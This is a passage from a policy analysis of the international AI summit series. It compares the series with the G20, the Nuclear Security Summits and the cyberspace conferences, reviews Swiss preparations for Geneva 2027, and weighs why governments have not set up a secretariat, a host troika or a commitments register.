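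Diplomats could also discuss cyber security elsewhere. In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, an appeal that companies and civil society groups could support as well as governments. A month later the UN General Assembly set up a working group on cyber security that every member state could join, alongside a smaller group of experts. Western governments had also long disagreed with Russia and China about how far states should control the internet, which limited what any broad conference could agree on. A secretariat might have found a host for a 2019 conference, but it could not have made that conference matter more than the UN negotiations.

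One lasting result of the series is the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which the Dutch government and 41 other founding members launched at The Hague in 2015 to help countries improve their defences against cyber attacks. Its members, which include governments, companies and international organisations, share experience on tasks such as drafting national strategies, training investigators and setting up teams that respond to attacks. The forum had a secretariat in The Hague from the start. The Dutch government supported it at first, and it later became an independent foundation.

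The forum now has more than 200 members and partners, and runs working groups and a public online library of projects. This offshoot had staff, and after the original meetings stopped it helped to organise two large conferences of its own, in Accra in 2023 and in Geneva in 2025.

The founders of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise picked a task that hardly anyone opposes, since both rich and poor countries want fewer successful cyber attacks. They let in whoever was interested and did not wait for every government at the conference to agree. The Dutch paid for the early years, which avoided a long negotiation over contributions. A host of an AI summit could do the same for a limited task, such as helping governments to test AI models.

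But the forum did not replace the conferences. Their most contentious subject was how states should behave towards one another online, and a body for sharing expertise could not take on that subject without losing the broad support it depends on.

### The three series compared

| | Host selection | Staff | Membership | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders' summits, since 2008 | Hosts named four years ahead in 2011, then rotation between regional groups | A temporary team in the host government; specialist help from the IMF, the OECD and others | Fixed, with a few guests | Continuing |
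| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | Volunteers; the United States held the first and last | Sherpas and their deputies; the host's own team | About fifty invited countries, fairly stable | Ended by agreement; a contact group and five action plans followed |
| Global Conferences on Cyberspace, 2011–2017 | Volunteers | The host's own team | None; open to many kinds of participant | Lapsed after New Delhi; the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise continues |

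None of the three series ever had a general secretariat, and the G20 has lasted since 2008 without one, so a summit series does not need one to survive. Unlike the cyberspace conferences, the G20 has a list of members who take turns holding the presidency. When one presidency ends, another member has to take over, and a country that refused its turn would be letting down identifiable partners. On this evidence, an agreed order of hosts would do more to keep the AI summits going than a small staff would.

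The evidence that fixed membership kept the G20 going is thin, however. The G20 brings together the largest economies, and their importance may explain both the fixed membership and the group's survival. Their leaders might have gone on meeting under almost any rules. The AI summits would also have to negotiate a membership list from nothing, whereas the G20 leaders inherited theirs from the finance ministers in 2008.

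External political events also complicate the comparison. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other members of the G8 suspended it and Russia withdrew from the Nuclear Security Summits, but it kept its seat in the G20. All three were informal groups with similar structures, so their topics and participants presumably affected these outcomes more than their organisation did.

Changes of government also matter, as a fourth series shows. The United States launched the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate in March 2009, with a secretariat inside the US State Department. Leaders' representatives had met 24 times by September 2016. Hajnal records that the forum held a final ministerial meeting that November and ceased to exist once the Trump administration succeeded Obama's. Staff had kept the forum meeting regularly for seven years, but they all worked for one government, and the forum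 ended when that government lost interest. In September 2017 Canada, the European Union and China revived its work under a new name.

The selection is also biased toward series that lasted long enough to be named and written about. Others must have ended after one or two meetings because they had no host for the next. If those were easy to find, the case for giving someone the job of looking for the next host might seem stronger.

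The AI summits most resemble the cyberspace conferences in how they find hosts, their loose membership and the lengthening gaps between meetings. But the cyberspace conferences mainly drew foreign ministers and specialists, while the AI summits attract heads of government and the chief executives of very large companies. That makes it easier to find a host, because hosting brings prestige and perhaps investment. It also makes the series more dependent on leaders continuing to think the subject is worth the trip, and the cyberspace conferences offer little guidance on that.

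## Geneva 2027: a host that is considering a more permanent structure

Swiss officials appear to be the only ones from a host government to have publicly considered a permanent structure for the AI summits. The only evidence is one sentence in an account of an online workshop. The Swiss cabinet has since given the Geneva summit a leader, a theme and a budget, but has not announced a standing body.

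### What the officials said in May 2026

The workshop took place on 6 May 2026. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi had planned it as a private meeting at RightsCon in Zambia, but moved it online when they could no longer hold it in person. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), part of the ministry that leads the summit preparations, co-hosted it. More than 65 people from five regions took part.

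According to the organisers, the officials wanted to help the series' work and results carry over from one summit to the next. They were "thinking carefully about how to institutionalise the summit series" without duplicating other forums, such as the UN's dialogue on AI or AI for Good, a yearly conference in Geneva.

The account paraphrases the officials, and both organisers want more continuity, so the organisers may have given the remark more weight than the speakers intended. But the officials probably did say something close to it, because OFCOM co-hosted the event and could easily have asked for a correction if the account had been badly wrong. It is much less clear what the officials meant. They could have been thinking of a secretariat, a formal link to a UN body or an agreed order of hosts. They had not yet settled the date, format or scope of their own summit, so they are unlikely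 to have had a detailed plan for the whole series.

No Swiss official appears to have raised the idea again in public. The cabinet's announcement of 12 August does not mention it, and neither does the summit page that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications published two days later. Officials may be sounding out other governments first, which would be sensible because the plan needs their consent. They may also have set the idea aside to concentrate on organising a large event. With little more than six months left, the second explanation is becoming more likely.

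### What Switzerland has set up

The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the preparations, together with the foreign and economics ministries. Fabiola Gianotti, the cabinet's delegate, coordinates their work. According to the Swiss government, her tasks are to help shape the summit's positioning, attract senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that might come out of it. Until 2025 she ran CERN, which some two dozen governments jointly fund. That experience would be useful for designing a permanent institution, but the cabinet has not asked her to design one.

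The main event will cost an estimated six million francs, which will come from the existing budget, and outside contributions will supplement it. Sponsors will have no influence over the summit's direction, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A permanent office that accepted company money would need the same rule.

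Three staff would cost less than a tenth of that estimate each year, at the 150,000 euros a post assumed earlier for a small secretariat. Switzerland could afford them, but the office would still need money every year after the summit had been paid for.

The government has also started "Road to Geneva", a programme of events and consultations before the summit. Outside organisations can apply to add their own events. One approved event was a conference on 10 November near Lausanne about how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

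| Arrangement | Purpose | After June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Coordinates the preparations | No announced role |
| Budget of nearly six million francs | Pays for the main event | No announced funding |
| Road to Geneva | Gathers ideas and builds interest beforehand | Ends with the summit |
| Summit website | Gives news, dates and answers to common questions | Could become an archive if someone maintained it |
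| New partnerships and initiatives | Give the summit practical results | Meant to last, but nobody has the announced task of following them up |

The new partnerships and initiatives are the only things the cabinet intends to have "a lasting impact beyond the summit". A host can achieve this without changing how the series works. Current AI, for example, came out of the Paris summit with its own money and did not need a summit office. Most summit promises have no money or staff of their own, which makes them much easier to forget.

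### A cautious government with a domestic audience

Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told a business forum in Bern on 15 September that his most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026). He also wanted Switzerland to contribute to international cooperation, because no country alone can answer all the open questions about AI regulation.

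A summit held mainly to promote the host country has served most of its purpose by the closing session, so the host has little reason to pay for years of follow-up. Switzerland is a partial exception, because a permanent office would probably be in Geneva and would strengthen the city's position as a centre of diplomacy. Other governments would notice this advantage too, and a dispute over location was one of the difficulties facing the proposed G20 secretariat.

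Rösti has been cautious about international rules. In July he called international governance of AI positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In the autumn Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic MP, and 14 colleagues proposed that Switzerland use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks. The cabinet partly shared their concern but rejected the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still adopt a motion that the cabinet opposes.

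A cabinet could consistently reject a treaty and support a small secretariat, because a treaty would restrict what governments and companies may do, while a secretariat would mainly keep records and ask questions. But the decision suggests that ministers are wary of using their summit to start a process they cannot control afterwards, and creating a permanent secretariat would start such a process, if a much milder one.

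Pressure from parliament could still improve the follow-up. Members from all parliamentary groups want global AI risks at the centre of the summit (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wants the summit to achieve more than a group photo (Andrey, 2026, *Parldigi direkt*). These politicians do not need a secretariat to keep pressing for a more ambitious summit. In December 2027 they could ask the cabinet what it had done since Geneva to keep Switzerland's own promises, and it would have to reply. They could not oblige other governments to answer.

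### A follow-up mechanism before the summit

The request for follow-up reached the government four months before the cabinet set the summit's direction. On 1 April 2026 the conference organiser GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on the peaceful use of technology, held a roundtable with 42 participants. Two Swiss ambassadors, Thomas Schneider and Markus Reubi, helped moderate it. The organisers also received 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. They presented the findings at a government consultation meeting in Bern on 13 April.

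In the thirteenth of their fifteen recommendations, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation propose establishing a follow-up mechanism before the summit, so that someone carries out and tracks its results afterwards. Some respondents went further and proposed a standing platform in Geneva or a permanent governance mechanism. The findings do not specify how many respondents did so, or who would join, fund or direct the platform.

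Schneider's guiding questions concerned Swiss strengths, gaps in AI governance, possible partners, practical tools and ways to include more people. None covered what should happen to the series after Geneva, so the respondents who wanted a permanent platform seem to have raised the idea themselves. However, the organisers warn that their consultation was not a representative survey. Most participants worked for Swiss universities, companies and associations. Some of them would probably benefit from a permanent AI platform in Switzerland, so a similar consultation in New Delhi or Abu Dhabi might have found less enthusiasm for Geneva.

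The advice on timing is sound. While negotiators are still drafting the Geneva texts, the Swiss can insist that every promise has a deadline and a named person responsible for it, but once drafting ends they can only request these additions.

But the recommended mechanism would cover only the results of the Geneva summit. It would not check what companies had done since Seoul or what became of New Delhi's work on languages, and it would not help the UAE prepare for 2028. Switzerland could follow this advice and leave the series no better organised. To make the mechanism serve the series, the Swiss would have to add the older commitments and arrange for the Emirati government to take it over.

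The Emirati government might be willing to cooperate. When President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host, he said he looked forward to working with the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Neither government has said that this cooperation will include tracking commitments.

### A register without a new bureaucracy

Participants in the May workshop wanted more specific forms of follow-up: a public register listing each commitment with a named owner and a timetable, a review halfway between summits, and some independent monitoring. The Asian group suggested that anyone proposing a session should state in advance who would own the resulting commitments and how they would be reviewed. That would take almost no extra effort, since the host already decides which sessions to accept.

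Latin American participants wanted enforceable language on human rights, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains. That would be much harder to achieve, because a register cannot make a voluntary declaration binding. The North American group imagined yearly reviews of named members, but accepted that a simple list of commitments might be a more realistic start.

According to the Global Network Initiative, the participants were not asking for a new bureaucracy. However, the models they discussed all depend on staff:

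- In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records. UN officials prepare some of the documents. Participants liked the practice of marking progress in traffic-light colours.
- The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative checks how openly countries report their income from oil, gas and minerals. It has an international secretariat in Oslo.
- The Global Network Initiative has outside assessors examine how its member companies protect free expression and privacy, and its own employees organise the process.
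- The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, keeps working groups going between meetings with the help of a small secretariat in Geneva.

A summit register would be far smaller than any of these. One or two people could probably maintain a list of several dozen commitments, write to their owners twice a year and publish the replies. But they would need a salary, an official email address and a supervisor, so someone would have to set up a very small office.

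The halfway review would be the hardest part to staff. If the UAE held its summit in June 2028, the review would fall around December 2027. By then Gianotti would probably have finished her work, and the Emirati organisers would be busy planning their own summit. Switzerland could solve this by keeping two officials in place for a year after the Geneva summit. They could run the review, hand the register to the UAE and then return to their old jobs. This would help with only one handover, but other governments would not have to agree to it.

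### The Oxford update of July 2026

The original Oxford memo's timetable for a small secretariat had slipped by almost a year when Velasco and colleagues published their follow-up on 15 July 2026. They report that the summits have grown in scale and participation, but think continued informality limits the series' long-term effect on policy.

Their account of progress is fair, but much of that progress did not come from their recommendations. More governments took part because France and India invited more, and hosts are in place through 2028 because governments volunteered. The follow-up argues that the next phase should focus on "institutional maturity", with a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, two tracks of participants and more technical meetings.

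The follow-up appeared four weeks before the Swiss cabinet set the direction of its summit. The cabinet's announcement contains none of these four elements, but this is weak evidence that it rejected them, since four weeks is very little time to change a plan that several ministries have already negotiated.

Switzerland could act on some of this advice alone by holding a technical meeting before the summit, lending officials to a small team and writing a handover guide for the UAE. It would need the other hosts to coordinate an agenda for several summits, and could not give some countries a permanent place in a separate track without their agreement. The steps it could take alone are also the least controversial, so it could take them even while staying silent on the larger proposals.

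### How much can outsiders do?

Outside groups have started work without waiting for a secretariat. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* pledged to track summit commitments and announced regular video calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The coalition also wanted to use AI for Good and the UN dialogue to discuss what the summits had achieved.

| Task | What outsiders can do | What requires a government |
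|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Collect public declarations, speeches and lists of signatories | Release private papers and confirm which list is correct |
| Tracking commitments | Compare public promises with public evidence | Ask other governments for an official reply |
| Consulting people | Hold workshops and gather written proposals | Decide which proposals to adopt |
| Handing over to the next host | Share their own experience of a summit | Explain the negotiations and introduce the people involved |

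Outsiders have done best at consultation. The April roundtable and the May workshop both brought the people preparing the Geneva summit together with their potential critics, and a small secretariat would hardly have organised them better. Tracking commitments is harder, because an outside researcher can check whether a company has published a safety policy but may not be able to find out whether a government has spent the money it promised.

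Partnership on AI also has a conflict of interest. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and all five later made safety commitments in Seoul. A tracker with these ties may find it awkward to publish a damaging result. But the companies may answer questions from an organisation they know and ignore the same questions from a campaign group. Partnership on AI also wants to advise the Swiss on what the summit should achieve, so it could later be assessing promises it had helped write.

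A host could give outside trackers some official standing without hiring anyone. The Geneva declaration could ask every signatory to name a contact person who would answer questions about its commitments. Any researcher could then write to these contacts, and a government that did not reply would at least be failing to do something it had agreed to do. The Swiss could also invite two organisations with different funders to track the commitments separately, which would make it harder for a friendly tracker to overlook a broken promise.

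### Would a small office conflict with the Swiss view?

In New Delhi in February 2026, Ambassador Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, said that AI was so broad and varied in its uses that "no one single institution and no one single instrument" could seize every opportunity and solve every problem, and that governments would have to live with some complexity. This might sound like a reason to reject a permanent structure.

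Schneider compared AI with engines. Over two hundred years, people have put engines into vehicles and factory machines and written thousands of technical, legal and social rules for them. Some rules apply to the machines, others to the roads they use, the people who operate them or the people they might harm. Rules for aeroplanes are more uniform across the world than rules for cars, because cars mostly stay in one area. He expects much the same for AI, with different rules for different uses.

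This is a good argument against a single world regulator for AI, but a weak one against a summit office, which would not regulate anything. The history of engines even suggests that permanent staff are useful when rules come from many places. A UN agency in Montreal helps governments agree on aviation standards, and UN staff in Geneva support negotiations on car standards, though neither governs engines as a whole.

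Schneider's own work also suggests that he does not object to permanent staff when they have a limited task. He led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under that treaty, the member governments will meet regularly with support from the Council of Europe's secretariat.

His warning against duplication is a more serious objection. He said in the same speech that Switzerland would try to build on existing processes, including the Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. A new office in Geneva that held its own yearly conference would compete with several of these for money and attention. Even a tracking office could duplicate some work, since the OECD already collects voluntary reports from companies on how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI.

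The Swiss could avoid most of the overlap by linking to the OECD's reports and recording only what governments and companies promised at the summits. Schneider described Switzerland's role as that of a facilitator. Keeping such a list would fit that role, but judging whether other governments had kept their promises would not, so the Swiss would probably have to leave that to outsiders.

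## Why governments have not adopted the proposals

No government appears to have said publicly that it accepts or rejects a secretariat, a host troika or a charter for the AI summits. One may have given its view in an unnoticed parliamentary answer or diplomatic letter, but no leader has taken up the idea in a speech, as Sarkozy did for the G20.

Governments have not adopted the proposals partly because no host appears to have asked them to decide on a secretariat or a charter, so none has had to explain a refusal. Governments do give reasons when they are asked to accept a text. When Britain refused to sign the summit statement in Paris, a spokesman said that the text did not deal sufficiently with national security and denied that Britain was following the United States (Newsday, 2025).

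Two official statements come close to explaining why governments have not adopted the proposals. American officials have rejected global governance of AI in general, and Swiss officials have said they do not want to duplicate other forums. Neither statement was a reply to the proposals. All the other explanations are inferences from what governments have done.

### Hosts gain from a free hand

Hosts benefit from controlling their summits, although none has said that it wants to keep that control. On the fifth day of the New Delhi summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters about more than 250 billion dollars in promised infrastructure investment, a Guinness World Record involving 250,000 students, and a declaration with more signatories than the Paris statement, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).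 A minister who measures success this way gains little from a report on what companies promised at the earlier summit in Seoul.

The summit was also a political display. In *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment published that week, the London think tank Chatham House reported that posters of Modi's face hung every few hundred metres. Switzerland is less showy but has similar interests. *Geneva as a stage*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), lists three goals for 2027: contributing to international AI governance, strengthening Geneva as a centre of cooperation, and presenting Switzerland as an innovative place for AI. A permanent office could help with the first two, but it would do little to advertise Swiss technology.

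In the Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues concede that the host's freedom has won leaders' commitment, and warn that formal rules could deter some countries from taking part. They add that the commitment may also be partly due to the determination of individual leaders, such as those of Britain and France. They think keeping governments committed matters more than any particular design.

However, few governments have this freedom to defend. Britain, South Korea and France have already held their summits, so they would lose almost nothing by having a secretariat, and it would follow up on their results. None of the three has proposed one. They may hope to host again, but this suggests that governments have another reason for not adopting the proposals.

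Keeping control with the host is also a much better reason to refuse a committee that writes the agenda than to refuse an archive. A small clerical secretariat would not have stopped Vaishnaw from announcing the same investments.

### The American position

The clearest official objection came from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and that governance had to be local because people's needs differ. He also said governments should not join international efforts that were purely symbolic or that sacrificed national self-determination.

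Kratsios did not mention a secretariat for the summits. He welcomed their shift from safety to action and then to impact, though he doubted the change was much more than cosmetic. He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintained a general atmosphere of fear. An official with these views is unlikely to want permanent staff to follow up on promises about AI safety.

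The United States had taken a similar line in Paris a year earlier. Vice President JD Vance told that summit he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article by the London defence think tank RUSI. The article also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States wanted a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If that report is right, American negotiators objected to naming an international organisation even in a non-binding statement.

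Yet the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to this kind of cooperation while opposing new governance bodies. In line with that reading, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was still convening the international network of such institutes in March 2026.

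The United States also sets up lasting arrangements of its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths, which the State Department coordinates. According to Brookings, the initiative had held two summits and gained 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and the department then invited applications for funding agreements worth up to 50 million dollars each. American officials evidently accept permanent staff and money when their own government is in charge, but it would not be in charge of a summit office in Geneva.

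American objections may also influence governments that do not share them. At a dialogue that Brookings reported on in August, participants said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about their access to leading American models. The US government had recently delayed the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Governments that depend on such models have some reason to avoid a dispute with Washington over a small secretariat.

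The Oxford memo also came at a bad time. It is dated January 2025, the month Trump returned to the White House, so there was hardly any chance to present it to the Biden administration, which had supported the safety institutes.

Still, the United States can only block arrangements that need it. Switzerland could keep an archive, and India, Switzerland and the UAE could form a troika, without American money or consent. The core group in the Oxford memo does need the United States, because it gives the country a permanent seat and would make little sense if that seat stayed empty.

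### Rivalry between the United States and China

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly linked their rivalry to how the AI summits are organised. But the two countries dominate the technology. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Brookings. An office that followed up on promises about advanced AI would therefore spend much of its time asking about American and Chinese companies. Both governments would want to know who employed its staff and who could read the answers it received.

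The office's location would be just as sensitive. The network of safety institutes is the obvious technical partner for a summit office, but China belongs to neither the network nor the OECD. Velasco and colleagues warn that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded. An office in Shanghai would raise the same objection from China's rivals. A membership list would add a dispute about which smaller countries deserve a seat.

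Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought that distrust between the two countries was limiting cooperation on AI governance, and that the countries might split over standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The participants expected little from the UN General Assembly in September unless the two countries worked together on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

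Even so, the two countries can share a forum. Both signed in New Delhi and belong to the G20. The International AI Safety Report has staff in Britain and Canada even though, as Chatham House notes, the United States did not back it. Rivalry is a strong reason to expect trouble over an office that judges companies or a committee in which both governments vote, but it hardly affects a troika of three other countries.

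### Other forums for the same subject

Swiss officials raised the danger of duplication while considering how to make the series more permanent, so they did not mean it as a reason to do nothing. But the concern is real, because the G7, the UN and China all held high-level meetings on AI within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, and many governments must have sent the same few specialists to several of them.

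| Forum | Who takes part | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | First session in July 2026; second in May 2027; no mandate after that |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by July 2026, none of them Western | China plans a headquarters in Shanghai |
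| Manchester Compact | The members of the G20 | A British proposal for 2027, with no agreed text |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 heads of state and government, UN officials and company executives | First meeting in July 2026 |

The UN dialogue is the most obvious alternative for governments outside the group of leading AI countries. A General Assembly resolution created it, giving it the formal mandate that the AI summits lack. Before the first session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. The session drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Palexpo, where the Swiss will also hold their summit (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister, announced the summit's dates there, so his government evidently considered the two compatible.

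But the General Assembly has given the dialogue only one more session, while the scientific panel has three years. Unless the Assembly extends the dialogue's mandate, it will end a month before the Geneva summit. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the first session as a real opportunity for poorer countries, while others found the debate abstract. The United States sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

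China has chosen the usual order, with a founding agreement before the meetings. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that few African countries had signed. The forum was run by American and European think tanks, so some scepticism was to be expected. The project suggests that China has not asked for a summit secretariat because it would prefer a permanent AI body in Shanghai.

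Britain's proposal is the most revealing because Britain started the AI summits. By September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was planning to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he said the Manchester Compact should ensure that people can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check developers' work. He said it should also ensure that the public is confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

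The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention the AI summits, although Geneva will host one during Britain's G20 presidency. A government that wants an agreement between the largest economies has good reasons to prefer the G20, whose fixed membership includes the United States and China and whose leaders meet every year. But neither Switzerland nor the UAE, the next two AI summit hosts, is a G20 member, so Britain would have to invite them as guests.

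Burnham's plan faces the same obstacles as the AI summits. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency but warns that Britain needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, mentions American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, so it will sit on the G20 troika as the previous host while Britain prepares the compact.

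If the G20 agreed on independent checks, it would have no secretariat to organise them. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which already houses the staff of the International AI Safety Report. The institute might well end up organising the checks too.

None of these forums has replaced the AI summits. The UN dialogue has one more session, China's organisation has no Western members, and the Manchester Compact is still a plan. But a finance ministry could reasonably wait to see which of them will last before paying for a summit office. That uncertainty would explain a delay in adopting the proposals better than a refusal to adopt them, and it may ease by the end of 2027.

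### No agreed purpose

Governments have never agreed on the purpose of the AI summits, and they rarely create an office without knowing what it is for. The Oxford memo describes three possible scopes for the summits: the safety of the most advanced AI, the safety and benefits of advanced AI, or all of this plus general questions such as the future of work. Velasco and colleagues note that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities.

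In the UN consultations, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings. Much of the pressure for follow-up on AI safety therefore comes from people who would not vote on a secretariat or pay for it.

Governments also disagree about how much a summit should achieve. Two months before New Delhi, India said it wanted practical long-term recommendations, not immediate binding regulations, according to Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India’s growing role in global AI discussions* (2025). Many of the people who advised the Swiss in April 2026 were frustrated with summits that produce principles but don't implement them, as ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026)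 records. A government that sees a summit as a place to exchange ideas and sign up investors will see no need for an implementation office.

This explanation, too, is an inference. It helps explain why governments have not adopted a charter, which has to state a purpose, or a steering committee, which has to choose subjects. It is weaker for a contact list, which is useful whatever the summit is about. It is also weaker for an office, which could record promises on safety, languages and energy and leave governments to argue about which matters most.

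### The case for smaller meetings

Some critics of the summits would not want them strengthened even if governments were willing. In a February 2026 comment, Chatham House argued that the New Delhi summit was too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce a meaningful agreement on international governance. It said solutions would come from "splintering to scale", in which smaller meetings of experts or regional groups could test an idea, build trust in it and later take it to a large gathering.

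Its examples include the International AI Safety Report, work on technical standards, and efforts by civil society to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross, such as helping to make biological weapons. A conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was due the following week, with scientists from China and many other countries and no host government's prestige at stake. Countries that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results.

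The argument is strong where the work is technical. Twenty specialists can agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, which ninety ministers could not do themselves. The report has also shown that scientists can keep working together when their governments disagree. Officials with limited time may achieve more in a month by drafting a common test than by negotiating the voting rules of a steering committee.

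This argument is weaker against a small secretariat. Scaling up the work of smaller groups requires a large meeting at the end, and somebody has to tell its organisers what those groups have produced. A host that began preparing a year before the meeting, with no record of that work, could easily miss it. Chatham House itself accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none, and warns that small meetings can repeat the inequalities of power that weaken large ones.

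Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. If so, governments might reasonably wait until then. But Bush could call G20 leaders to Washington quickly in 2008 because their finance ministers had been meeting for nine years. After a serious AI accident, an up-to-date list of the responsible officials in ninety capitals would be worth far more than it costs to maintain.

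### Do only the summits bring leaders and companies together?

The usual answer to this criticism is that the AI summits offer something no other meeting does. Velasco wrote in January 2025 that the safety commitments companies made in Seoul could not have come from a forum centred on governments, such as the G7 or the G20.

That claim was already too strong, because the G7 had produced its voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and later events have weakened it further. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI to lunch with G7 leaders in Évian. A month later the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting, with members including the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and several heads of state. Brookings treats the presence of company leaders as a general trend.

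Only the AI summits have regularly brought American and Chinese officials together with the leading companies and dozens of other governments. China is not in the G7, and Brookings names no American or Chinese leader among the members of the commission. The UN dialogue includes every country and admits companies, but the United States sent a junior delegation. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but companies have no regular place at its leaders' meetings.

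This is a good argument for holding another summit but a much weaker one for adding a secretariat. The companies came to Seoul and New Delhi without one. They came because heads of government did, and heads of government came partly because the host was free to make the event important. A secretariat would help only after a summit, by asking the companies what they had done.

### Which proposals each explanation blocks

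| Explanation | Basis | Archive or advisory troika | Small secretariat | Steering committee, core group or charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government has proposed it | The public record | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Other forums may take over | Partly stated, by Swiss officials | Small reason to wait | Reason to wait | Strong reason to wait |
| Hosts want control | Inferred | Hardly matters | Matters if staff judge promises | Blocks |
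| The United States opposes new bodies | Stated about AI governance in general; inferred for the summits | Hardly matters | Limits who will join or pay | Blocks |
| The United States and China are rivals | Inferred | Hardly matters | Disputes over location and staff | Probably blocks |
| No agreed purpose | Inferred | Hardly matters | Limits staff to clerical work | Blocks |

The large political explanations account well for why there is no steering committee, core group or charter, and any one of these explanations might be enough. They do not explain why nobody has formed a troika that only shares contacts and papers. India, Switzerland and the UAE could have formed one in February without asking the United States or China, agreeing on the purpose of the series or giving up control of their own summits.

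The most likely reason is that organising a handover gives a government extra work in the busiest months before or after its own summit, while most of the benefit goes to later hosts. India and Switzerland may also have thought that dealing with each other directly was enough. No official in the three capitals had the job of thinking about the summit after next.
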